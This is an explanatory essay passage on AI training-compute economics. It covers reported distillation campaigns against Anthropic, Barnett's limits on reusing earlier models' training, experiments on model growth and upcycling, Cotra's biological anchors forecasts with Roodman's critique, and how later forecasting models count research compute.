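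The reported scale has grown. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* cites Anthropic's accusation that operators linked to Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026. By September, Anthropic had counted almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026).

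The number of exchanges doesn't show how much compute the students saved. Anthropic says distillation can provide abilities at "a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently, but gives no figure. Some of the exchanges also served other purposes, such as grading answers or writing tasks for reinforcement learning. There are few outside checks. Denain and Wu mention that a Z.ai model often identifies itself as Claude, but they consider this weak evidence because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

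A teacher's answers can be cheap. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost $650,000 if they averaged 5,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, both of which are assumptions. Even ten times that would be less than 5% of the roughly $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. The company still had to pay for its base models, its own reinforcement learning and the chips for both.

If users pay for the teacher's answers, its owner recovers some of its costs, but it has no way to charge each student's developer a share of the cost of training the teacher. A student's low cost accurately reflects the cost of following the teacher, but its developer could not have trained it that way before the teacher existed.

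## Building each new model on the last

If a developer's new flagship model could take over what its predecessors learned, the compute already used to train them would partly replace new compute, and newcomers without an old model would find it harder to catch up. Matthew Barnett estimated this effect in Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) and concluded that it is modest, because training runs have grown so fast that all the earlier ones together are small compared with the latest.

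### Why fast growth limits the benefit

Suppose a developer trains one model a year, training compute grows by a factor *r* each year, and the latest run takes *C*. The run before it took *C*/*r*, the one before that *C*/*r*², and so on. If every model passes on everything to the next, the latest one benefits from the sum:

*A* = *C*(1 + 1/*r* + 1/*r*² + …).

Barnett calls *A* the adjusted compute, meaning the compute that a model trained from scratch would need to perform equally well. Let *S* be the series in brackets. Dividing each term by *r* gives 1/*r* + 1/*r*² + …, which is *S* without its first term. So *S* − *S*/*r* = 1, and

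*A*/*C* = *S* = *r*/(*r* − 1).

If compute doubles every year, perfect reuse at most doubles the latest budget. If it grows fivefold, the limit is 1.25.

Some of the old training will probably be lost at each step. If only a fraction *a* carries over, the adjusted compute in year *n* is *A*ₙ = *C*ₙ + *aA*ₙ₋₁. Training from two years ago has then passed through two steps and counts for only *a*² of its original amount, so

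*A*/*C* = 1 + *a*/*r* + (*a*/*r*)² + … = *r*/(*r* − *a*).

In 2023, training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year, which gives a limit of 1.3. If developers stopped raising their budgets and only hardware improved, by a factor of 1.3 a year, Barnett puts the limit at 4.1. (The formula gives 4.3 for exactly 1.3, so he probably used a slightly higher unrounded rate.) Reaching the 4.1 limit would take a long time, since three yearly runs at 1.3-fold growth add up to only 2.4 times the latest one. At 4.2-fold growth, three runs already add up to 1.29 times the latest one.

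The result also depends on how often a developer trains a new model, because *r* is the growth from one model to the next. At fivefold yearly growth, a developer that trains a new model every six months has an *r* of √5, or about 2.24, and a limit of 1.8.

### The calculation with 2026 growth rates

Barnett's growth rates are now out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and the total computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year. The last column of the table shows how long ordinary growth at each rate would take to match the gain from perfect reuse.

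| What grows | Yearly factor | Limit with perfect reuse | Limit if half carries over | Equivalent growth time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2023 estimate | 4.2 | 1.31 | 1.14 | 2 months |
| Hardware only, 2023 estimate | 1.3 | 4.33 | 1.63 | 5.6 years |
| Training compute, 2026 estimate | 5 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 2 months |
| Computing power of new chips, 2026 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 7 months |
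| Chip performance per dollar, 2026 | 1.49 | 3.04 | 1.51 | 2.8 years |

At the current rate, even perfect reuse would bring a given level of compute forward by only about two months. Reuse would matter more if growth slowed, and there are two reasons to expect that. First, longer training runs have provided about a third of the increase in compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects them to stop making economic sense beyond about nine months. Run length has grown 1.4-fold a year and, according to Epoch AI, will reach that point around 2027. Without this contribution, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold and the limit would rise to 1.39. Second, leading companies have been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI argues that once they have most of them, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production, which would make the 2.5-fold row more relevant.

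Barnett's assumption of steady growth also does not hold for some of the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, but they did not always produce the best models. Growth of less than threefold over that period is less than 1.55-fold a year, which puts the limit on the potential gain at 2.8 or more. For a model like GPT-5, which probably took less compute than its predecessor, the limit is higher still. The actual gain depends on how much of the old training carries over.

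### A teacher or inherited weights

Barnett describes two ways to pass training from an old model to a new one. One is kickstarting, in which the old model acts as a teacher early in the new model's training. This resembles distillation into smaller students, except that the new model is meant to overtake its teacher. The new model can have any architecture, but it has to relearn what the old one had learned. Barnett cites Schmitt and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that a kickstarted model could reach a baseline in as little as a tenth of the usual training steps. If that held for language models, *a* would be about 0.9, and the limit at fivefold growth would be 1.22.

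The other way is to start the new model from the old weights, which avoids relearning but ties the developer to older methods. Weights only have meaning within a particular network. A network built from convolutions, which combine neighboring words, has no weights that correspond to the attention mechanism of a Transformer. A developer who wants to keep the weights therefore has to keep much of the design. Barnett represents this with

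*A*ₙ = *βP*ₙ*C*ₙ + *A*ₙ₋₁,

where *P*ₙ is the efficiency of the best current algorithms and *β* is the share of that efficiency a developer can get while keeping the old weights. Training from scratch gives *P*ₙ*C*ₙ. If effective compute (*P* times *C*) grows by a factor *R* a year, the old model contributes only 1/*R* of what a new run from scratch would achieve. Inheriting its weights is worthwhile only if

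*β* > 1 − 1/*R*.

Barnett assumes that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, a figure taken from research on computer vision. Together with fivefold growth in compute, this makes *R* 12.5, so *β* has to be above 0.92 for building on the old model to be worthwhile. A developer who loses a tenth of the efficiency of current algorithms by doing so would do better to start over. The loss can be large. For example, Rerun, which was trained from scratch, beat OpenAI Five with a fifth of the compute.

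The equation is probably too pessimistic about small changes. Most new language models are still Transformers, and a developer can change the training data or the optimizer without discarding any weights. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the old training survives these changes.

### How much of the old training carries over

Liew and Kato (2025) studied the reuse of pretrained models with more than 450 training runs in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*. They pretrained base models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, saved copies at different points, and gave each copy a second stage of pretraining. They kept some copies the same size and trained them on code or mathematics. They enlarged the others, either by stacking a second copy of the layers on top of the first or by widening each layer, and then continued training them on web text.

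The formula that best predicted the final loss was

*L* = *K* × *D*₁^(−*α*₁) × *D*₂^(−*α*₂ + *α*₃ ln *D*₁) + *E*,

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages and the other letters are positive constants. A larger *D*₁ gives the second stage a better start, but it also brings the exponent of *D*₂ closer to zero, so each further token helps less.

In a version of the formula that also includes model size, stacked models have an *α*₂ of 0.119 and an *α*₃ of 0.003. For a base trained on 1 billion tokens, the exponent is −0.119 + 0.003 × 20.7, or about −0.057. Ten times as much second-stage training then reduces the data-dependent part of the loss by 12%. For a base trained on 100 billion tokens, the exponent is −0.043 and the reduction is 9%.

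Liew and Kato also tried a formula in which only the total, *D*₁ + *D*₂, matters. This is close to Barnett's perfect reuse, because it treats old training as equivalent to new. For enlarged models, its error was roughly ten times that of their own formula. The test is somewhat unfair to perfect reuse, since their formula has more adjustable constants and the simple sum gives full weight to tokens that took only half as much compute in the smaller model, but it is hard to explain a tenfold difference that way. A formula like the one in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, which has no interaction between the two stages, had nearly three times the error of Liew and Kato's formula for stacked models.

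The benefit of a longer-trained base can fade quickly. The researchers doubled the size of a 0.5-billion-parameter model after either 9 billion or 74 billion tokens of training. After another 148 billion tokens, the model grown from the longer-trained base had a loss 0.008 lower (2.191 against 2.200). After 258 billion tokens, the gap was 0.004, so eight times as much initial training had made almost no difference.

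If the formula is right, the longer-trained base will eventually fall behind. Liew and Kato did not see this in the larger model, and the differences in a much smaller one were too small to distinguish from noise. The reason for the slowdown is also unclear. Longer-trained bases had larger gradients in the second stage, which suggests they are harder to adjust, but several other measurements showed no clear pattern.

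The two researchers also calculated when inherited weights stop being useful. For a base with 100 billion parameters, this happens when both stages last about 13 trillion tokens. At that point, a model twice the size would do just as well if trained from scratch on 13 trillion tokens. For a base with a trillion parameters, their approximation gives a threshold of only about 2.6 trillion tokens. These bases are 100 and 1,000 times larger than any in the experiments, so the exact thresholds are not very reliable. The more reliable finding is that *a* depends on how long both models train, a possibility Barnett had raised.

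### Growing models in small steps

A new model can reuse nearly all the compute spent on older models if those models have had relatively little training. Yano, Takase and colleagues built models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters by repeatedly enlarging the previous one (*Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion*, 2025). Training all four from scratch would take 20.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. They shortened the later runs so that the whole chain took 15.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, the same as training the largest model alone from scratch and 25% less than training all four that way.

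The last step of the chain took 11.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The resulting model beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with the full 15.4 × 10²¹ FLOP on five of seven benchmarks. The ratio of the two budgets is 1.33, which matches *r*/(*r* − 1) for the chain's fourfold growth per step. The chain was trained on more text in total, but limiting it to the same amount of unique text as the model trained from scratch gave similar results.

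These models trained on only 30 to 40 tokens per parameter at each step, which may explain why Yano and colleagues gained so much more from the old weights than Liew and Kato's formula would suggest for a heavily trained model. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), Mallik, Janowski and colleagues found a similar limit in models with 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They shrank the inherited weights to 40% of their original values, filled the rest of the larger network with zeros and added random noise. Doubling the model's size was most reliable, and beyond a certain growth factor, training from scratch worked better. The gains were greatest with up to 20 tokens per parameter.

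If compute grows fivefold a year and is split evenly between parameters and tokens, models would grow about 2.2-fold a year, close to the recommended doubling. The amount of training is a bigger obstacle, since developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B. Mallik and colleagues note that developers rarely use the method for large models, which they attribute to its complexity and the lack of guidance on settings. The larger number of training tokens may be another reason.

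Mallik and colleagues found that an enlarged model does not need to start out behaving exactly like the old one. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) concluded that preserving the old model's behavior is not a reliable way to choose among starting points. In *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025), the loss jumped when researchers added layers, seemingly erasing the earlier progress. But the enlarged model ended with a much lower loss than a full-size model trained from scratch for the same 120,000 steps.

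Developers can also reuse old weights after some changes of architecture. In upcycling, a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying part of each layer several times, then trains the copies to specialize. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes this as a built-in feature of a software library for training large models. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) found the same interaction as in enlarged models. The copies of a heavily trained network start so close to a good solution that they are slow to become different from each other. For a base with a billion parameters, the researchers estimate that training from scratch becomes more efficient after only about 4 billion tokens.

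### When the old model helps with research

Barnett notes that his calculation leaves out the help an old model can give researchers in finding better algorithms. Such help would benefit the next model even if it inherited no weights and never learned from the old model's answers. His equations assume that algorithmic progress proceeds at the same rate whatever the models can do. In 2023, he could point only to limited tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. He left open whether including this effect would change his conclusion.

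A rough calculation suggests that an old model could help more by speeding up algorithmic research than by having its training reused. Suppose algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year without help, and an old model makes this progress 25% faster. After one year, algorithms are 2.5^0.25, or 1.26, times as efficient as they would have been without the model. This is about the same as the 1.25-fold gain from perfect reuse when compute grows fivefold. After three years, the gain from faster research reaches 2.0, while the gain from reuse stays at 1.25. Faster algorithmic progress also makes old weights less worth keeping, because *β* then has to be even closer to 1.

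It is hard to tell from public evidence how much models speed up research in practice. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about what it meant.

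OpenAI's figures are more open but provide less direct evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's base models have predicted unseen text over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss of these models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Help from older models could be part of the reason, but the loss alone can't separate its effect from those of other possible causes, such as larger runs, better data or ideas that people found without AI.

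A developer needs an old model's weights to build on them, but it can get research help by paying for access to a competitor's model. Its own older model is therefore valuable for research only to the extent that it is better than the best model the developer could rent. Using the older model for research also takes new compute each time.

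## How the biological anchors report counts evolution, research and training

A newborn child starts with a learning system that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, much as a new model starts with a recipe that was developed through earlier experiments. A forecaster who uses the brain to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require has to decide how much of that history to include. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives six answers, or "anchors", with medians from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

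### One model, copied many times

The requirement is for a single training run. In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra said she pictured one trained model, general enough that copies of it working throughout the economy would make the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Transformative AI could come before anyone can afford such a model if many specialized models did the job together, or later if data or training environments ran short.

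The number of copies doesn't enter into the requirement, because the developer has to pay for the whole run before the first copy exists.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
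| Genome | A search over as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last column gives Cotra's probability that, with 2020 algorithms, the workable method that uses the least compute needs roughly the amount the anchor predicts. The remaining 10% is her probability that even the evolution anchor is too low.

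### One lifetime

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. As she told Filan, it rests on the assumption that each synapse, a connection between two neurons, fires about once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten FLOP each time. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, which gives

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

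This figure takes the baby's way of learning as given and counts only the compute used to learn that way, so it is a marginal cost in the terms of the earlier sections. On its own, it is clearly too low an estimate for 2020 methods, since PaLM used two and a half times as much compute in 2022 and did not transform the economy.

Cotra raised the estimate about a thousandfold, for four reasons. Existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 needed about 100 lifetimes of reading, OpenAI Five 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, 10,000. A larger model also needs more data, so a tenfold error in its size becomes roughly a hundredfold error in training compute. Human-made products tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts, and she considered training a model more like manufacturing a product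 than running one. Finally, babies may be born with some knowledge of faces, language and how objects behave. Researchers might need trial and error to build this knowledge into a model, or the model might need extra training to learn it.

Only the last of these reasons concerns evolution, and the report gives no separate figure for it. Even if it accounted for the whole adjustment, evolution's contribution would equal about 1,000 lifetimes of computation, compared with 10¹⁷ lifetimes under the evolution anchor.

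The adjusted median was 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra then ruled out everything below 10²³ and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷, because companies could already have paid for such runs and would have had a strong incentive to if the runs worked. That removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸. People who expected transformative AI within a few years told her that this overestimated how efficient markets are.

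### All animal brains since the first neurons

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first nervous systems by the computation that went on in animals at any one moment. The time is about 600 million years, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. For the computation, she used nematodes, tiny worms of which about 10²¹ are alive today. At 10,000 FLOP per second each, they perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second together, and the total is

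10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Today's seven billion or so people perform nearly as much computation, about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, but there were far fewer people for almost all of this time. Small worms and similar animals therefore account for most of the total.

There are good reasons to think engineers could manage with less compute. Natural limits such as the food supply determined how many animals were alive, so there could have been more than the search required. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can die of an infection. Cotra accepted these points but left the median at 10⁴¹ FLOP, partly to make up for things she hadn't counted, such as the forerunners of neurons. That figure covers only the animals' brains, and simulating evolution would also require simulating the world they live in.

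AlphaStar's training suggests that the evolution figure is far too high for directed training. It took about 10²³ FLOP, as much as all animal brains together perform in a hundredth of a second. If engineers had to search as inefficiently as evolution did, AlphaStar would have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Cotra therefore considered it about 90% likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough, even with 2020 methods.

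Filan compared the choice between the two anchors to an old dispute in psychology over whether people are born with much of their knowledge or learn nearly all of it. Cotra pointed out that the parallel is imperfect, because people might learn almost everything during their lives using a learning procedure that took evolution a very long time to find. Evidence that a child learns a skill through experience therefore makes the lifetime anchor more plausible only if engineers can also obtain that procedure.

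### A search over something the size of a genome

The genome anchor includes a search for a good way of learning, but assumes that engineers search much more efficiently than evolution did. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, yet it contains the instructions for growing a brain with far more synapses than the genome has bytes. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that has as many parameters as the genome has bytes and performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second when running.

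Each trial has to be long, because it takes a while to find out whether one way of learning is better than another. She assumed 1 to 32 years of the model's own experience, which a computer could run through much faster. The middle of that range is about 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds, or five and a half years. With one trial per parameter, the search would take

7.5 × 10⁸ trials × 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second ≈ 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP.

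Her fuller calculation has a median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which is the compute of three billion human lifetimes but a thirty-millionth of the evolution anchor. The lifetime of learning that follows the search adds almost nothing to this total.

Nobody had built such a model. Ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter at each step, but this one would need millions. Researchers would have to work out how the genome directs the growth of a brain, or find something equally compact on their own. Cotra also noted that mice have about as much DNA as people. If genome size determined the cost, a model that could learn a new video game in an hour should have cost between $2 million and $3 million to train in 2020, but various attempts had failed to produce one. She found it more plausible that genome size indicates how many long trials an ordinary network would need.

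### Broad pretraining and light fine-tuning

The three neural-network anchors have a combined probability of 65%. They assume a network of roughly the brain's size, trained by ordinary methods, and share the formula

training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*.

- *F* is the computation for each second of the model's experience, with a median of 10¹⁶ FLOP. This is ten times the estimate for the brain, because Cotra expected human designs to be less efficient than natural ones.
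- *H* is the horizon, the number of seconds the model has to act before feedback can show whether a change has improved it.
- *P* is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of trials needed to set them. The median for *α* is 0.8.

The horizon causes most of the difference between these three anchors. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every word, while a model that learns a game may get feedback only when the game ends.

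A transformative model would probably need several skills with different horizons, and Cotra describes three views of how they combine. In the most optimistic view, nearly all of the training is predicting what comes next, which teaches the model general concepts, so it needs very little fine-tuning for any particular job. In her example, developers build a telephone customer service agent by training a model on a large collection of web text, fine-tuning it on transcripts of past calls, and continuing to improve it with ratings from supervisors or customers.

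This is the same arrangement as a base model with derived models, but the forecast doesn't divide the base among them.

The second view is that some fraction of the training has to consist of long trials, especially if the model must learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. Even a small fraction can then use almost all the compute. Suppose that 99% of the trials last one second and 1% last a year, or 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. The average is

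0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 315,000 seconds,

so the run takes 315,000 times as much compute as one with only one-second trials. For year-long trials to add no more than a tenth to the compute, there could be only one of them for every 315 million short ones. Fine-tuning that looks light when one counts examples can therefore be very heavy in FLOP.

The third view is a mixture of horizons, where each is ten times as long as the one before and receives a fixed share *q* of the remaining trials. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2. Cotra was initially most sympathetic to the second view but ended up very uncertain.

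Later practice fits the optimistic view until late 2024, but the growth of reinforcement learning since then makes "light" a less accurate description.

Evolution also informs the long-horizon anchor, but only its estimate of how long each trial lasts. Animals reproduce after months or years, so it may take that long to tell which of two brains learns better. The estimated number of trials comes from experience with neural networks. In a long-horizon training run, the training procedure is an outer loop that searches for a good way of learning, and each trial is an inner loop in which the model learns something new. The final training run therefore does some of the work that evolution did for people. The resulting model could do many jobs without a separate training run for each, because it can learn on the job.

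### Where human research enters

The requirement assumes that researchers start with the knowledge of 2020 and have about two to five years to design the training run. Cotra measures this effort in years and does not include compute for the researchers' experiments in the 10³¹ or 10³⁸ FLOP. The one exception is the trial and error that partly justifies raising the lifetime anchor.

Research compute enters the forecast through the budget instead. Part 4 of the report, on spending, estimates that a whole project in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, including experiments and salaries. It projects that this ratio will fall to between 2 and 10 as runs become more expensive, because developers will have more reason to economize on everything else. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took up to about 0.75% of US economic output for several years, so the report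 assumes that a transformative project could reach 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's output in total. If the whole project costs five times as much as the final run, the final run's share is 1% of one year's output.

Subtracting research from the budget has the same effect as adding it to the requirement. If a developer has *B* dollars, the final run costs *R* and the whole project costs *k* times as much, the developer can afford the project when

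*B*/*k* ≥ *R*, or equivalently *B* ≥ *kR*.

With *k* at 5, the developer needs five times the budget of the final run alone. At the growth rates in Cotra's report, that delays the forecast date by about a year and nine months. A ratio of 100 would delay it by five years.

Cotra's ratio of 5 was a reasonable guess. Epoch AI later estimated that three companies spent about four to ten times as much on total R&D compute as on final runs. Those figures leave out salaries, so the full ratios were higher. They also compare a year of a company's research with all the models it released, whereas Cotra's ratio is for one project with one final run.

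Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) reused the limit of 1% of US output, or $233 billion, and projected that the most expensive training run would pass it in 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. Its cost estimates cover only the compute for final runs, so they leave out research. By Cotra's ratio, a project with a $233 billion final run would cost nearly $1.2 trillion.

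The report treats research outside the project as algorithmic progress, which lowers the compute requirement every year, and doesn't count that research toward the compute for the first transformative system. Cotra told Filan that she knew less about the rate of this progress than about hardware prices or spending. She assumed that efficiency doubles every two to three years, which would make algorithms four to eight times as efficient after six years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that her figures for spending and hardware prices were fairly close to what happened, but gives an estimate from Epoch AI that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, or about 730 times over six years. If that estimate is right, the report's largest error about research was to underestimate how much a developer would benefit from research done elsewhere.

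### Roodman's two levels of training

David Roodman, who reviewed the draft, suggested replacing the separate anchors with a single model of both loops. In *Comments on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Roodman (2021) distinguishes the training of parameters from the training of hyperparameters, his broad term for everything about a design that is fixed before learning starts. The inner loop changes parameters while one network trains or one animal grows up. Each complete run of it is one step of the outer loop, which changes hyperparameters when researchers try another design or from one generation to the next.

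If a full inner run costs *c*, and the outer loop makes *M* trials that each cost a fraction *f* of a full run, the first system needs

*c* + *Mfc* = *c*(1 + *Mf*).

A later system that uses the same design needs only *c*. The lifetime anchor before its adjustment is the case in which *Mf* is zero. In the evolution anchor, *Mf* is 10⁴¹/10²⁴, or 10¹⁷. Figures from earlier sections show how far human research is from that:

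| Outer loop | Inner loop | Cost of outer loop relative to inner loop |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on small models | Training it once | 0.07 |
| OpenAI's research in 2024 | Its final training runs | 9.4, in dollars |
| Developing a model for sentence grammar | Training it once | 2,000 |
| Evolution since the first neurons | One human life | 10¹⁷ |

The gap between these outer loops partly reflects their different starting points. The researchers who tuned GPT-3 already had the Transformer, while evolution began with simple nets of nerve cells and had more left to find. The gap also exists because engineers can test an idea on a small model, which makes *f* tiny, and can usually tell why a design failed. An animal has to live its life before natural selection can act on the result.

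Roodman also objected that Cotra averaged her anchors' probability distributions, although the anchors contradict one another. He argued that when several uncertain measurements concern one quantity, their distributions should be multiplied together and rescaled, which favors values that are plausible under all of them. Multiplying two bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale, centered on 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, would give an estimate centered on 10³⁴·⁵ FLOP, which is unlikely under either curve.

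That rule is right for independent measurements, such as two weighings of the same stone, but the anchors are rival hypotheses about which working method will need the least compute. Someone who thinks engineers will either find a baby's way of learning easily or have to repeat most of evolution has no reason to settle on a figure halfway between. Averaging is the better rule here. The two-level model is still useful because every AI system needs both a design and a training run, but it doesn't supply values for *M* and *f*, and the anchors differ mostly in those two numbers.

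### Evolution's cost per person

Evolution produced the human way of learning once, and every person since has inherited it. It may therefore seem unfair to compare the whole 10⁴¹ FLOP with the cost of one brain. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever been born, so an equal division gives

10⁴¹/10¹¹ = 10³⁰ FLOP per person.

This is still a million times the computation of one lifetime. The share would fall to that level only after 10¹⁷ people had been born. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take more than 700 million years, which is longer than animals have had neurons.

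Evolution could not have produced the first human with 10³⁰ FLOP, because its whole history had to happen first, however many people were born later. At evolution's efficiency, that much compute, a million lifetimes' worth, would have covered about a hundred-billionth of the search needed.

Most of the computation also took place in other species. Even if everyone ever born had lived to 32, human brains would have performed only 10³⁵ FLOP, a millionth of the total. Many of the other animals were not our ancestors. The worms alive 100 million years ago, for example, had long been on a separate branch, and their brains contributed nothing to the design of ours. Our ancestors at that time were small mammals. If there were a billion of them, each with a mouse-like brain performing 10¹² FLOP per second, together they performed 10²¹ FLOP per second, a ten-thousandth of the rate Cotra uses for the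 whole period.

Evolution also produced crows, octopuses and dogs, which can also learn things their ancestors never encountered. Dividing evolution's compute among people alone assigns none of it to other animals. A fairer method would follow the family tree, like the Shapley rule for models that branch from a common base. All animals would share the compute for the first nervous systems, mammals would share the compute for early mammal brains, and people alone would be assigned the compute used since their line separated from that of chimpanzees, about six million years ago. If a million ancestors with human-sized brains were alive throughout that period, it took about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, or 2 × 10²⁴ per person. Earlier periods add very little per person because their compute is shared among so many more animals.

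| How the 10⁴¹ FLOP is divided | FLOP per person | In human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| The first human is charged for everything | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Equally among all people ever born | 10³⁰ | 10⁶ |
| Along the family tree, by the Shapley rule | about 2 × 10²⁴ | about 2 |
| Equally among all animals that ever lived | about 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

The last row assumes that a typical animal was a worm that lived for 12 days. The figures are very rough, but they differ by 31 powers of ten, far more than any uncertainty about populations or brains. Each divides up the same evolutionary past, and none is an estimate of what it would take to find a comparable way of learning again.

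Children benefit from evolution's search because they inherit the genome and grow a brain from it without anyone having to understand how. The genome is public, so AI developers can read it, but nobody knows how to turn it into a training recipe. Developers do have text that people have written, and they know from the human example that efficient learning is possible. They still have to find a learning method for their models, and how much compute that takes depends on how well they search.

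## How later forecasting models treat research compute

Cotra treated research outside the project as a background trend, with algorithms improving at a fixed rate regardless of research spending. Three later models replace the trend with an equation in which research produces the progress. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, published by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy in 2023, extends the biological anchors report to estimate how long AI would take to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the effects of automation on the whole economy. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will take over coding and research at a leading AI company.

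### Research as a lower compute requirement

All three models rest on the same definition:

effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute.

Software efficiency starts at 1 in a base year. When algorithms become ten times as efficient, each physical FLOP counts as ten effective FLOP. The compute requirement is fixed in effective FLOP, so the physical compute needed falls as algorithms improve. Davidson's median requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so 10³³ physical FLOP would be enough with software a thousand times as efficient.

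Neither figure includes the FLOP that researchers use to find better algorithms. These FLOP affect the forecast only by raising software efficiency, so adding them to the requirement as well would count them twice.

Davidson kept Cotra's probability distribution for the training compute required, but his median date is 2043, while hers is 2053. His date is also for a more demanding milestone, AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He attributes about six years of the difference to AI systems speeding up research and economic growth before they reach that level, and about two years to faster growth in spending on the largest training run. Other changes made his date somewhat later.

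### How research produces progress

GATE has the simplest equation. If *S* is software efficiency and *I* is yearly spending on software research, then

growth rate of *S* = *θ* × *S*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*.

- *θ* is a constant that matches the equation to the rate of progress at the start.
- *φ* represents how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. The default is 0.32.
- *λ* represents how much extra spending speeds up progress. The default is 0.14.

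Epoch AI starts the simulation in 2025 with $5 billion a year of research spending and a *θ* of 0.0307, which gives

0.0307 × 1 × (5 × 10⁹)^0.14 ≈ 0.70.

Software efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year, so it doubles in about a year. Doubling spending speeds up progress by only 10%. Once software is ten times as efficient, the growth rate falls by about half, and spending would have to rise about 190-fold to restore it. A separate term slows progress further as software approaches an assumed ceiling.

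The $5 billion estimate covers only salaries, for 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, and leaves out experiments. For *λ*, Epoch AI began with an estimate of 0.4 for research labor, taken from the development of the chess program Stockfish, and multiplied it by 0.35 because extra money buys less than a proportional increase in labor. The AI Futures Project describes GATE as splitting research into tasks and including experiment compute, but GATE's equation contains only total spending.

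Davidson fitted a similar relationship to historical data. Each time cumulative spending on software research doubles, software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times, a 2.4-fold increase. GATE implies the same return on research labor, since 0.4/0.32 is 1.25. Davidson, however, treats human work, AI work and experiment compute separately. When AI does half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. With very many AI workers, the same formula gives up to an eightfold increase, before accounting for any shortage of experiment compute.

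The AI Futures Model goes into the most detail about what researchers do:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput,

growth rate of *S* = *S*^(−*β*) × research effort.

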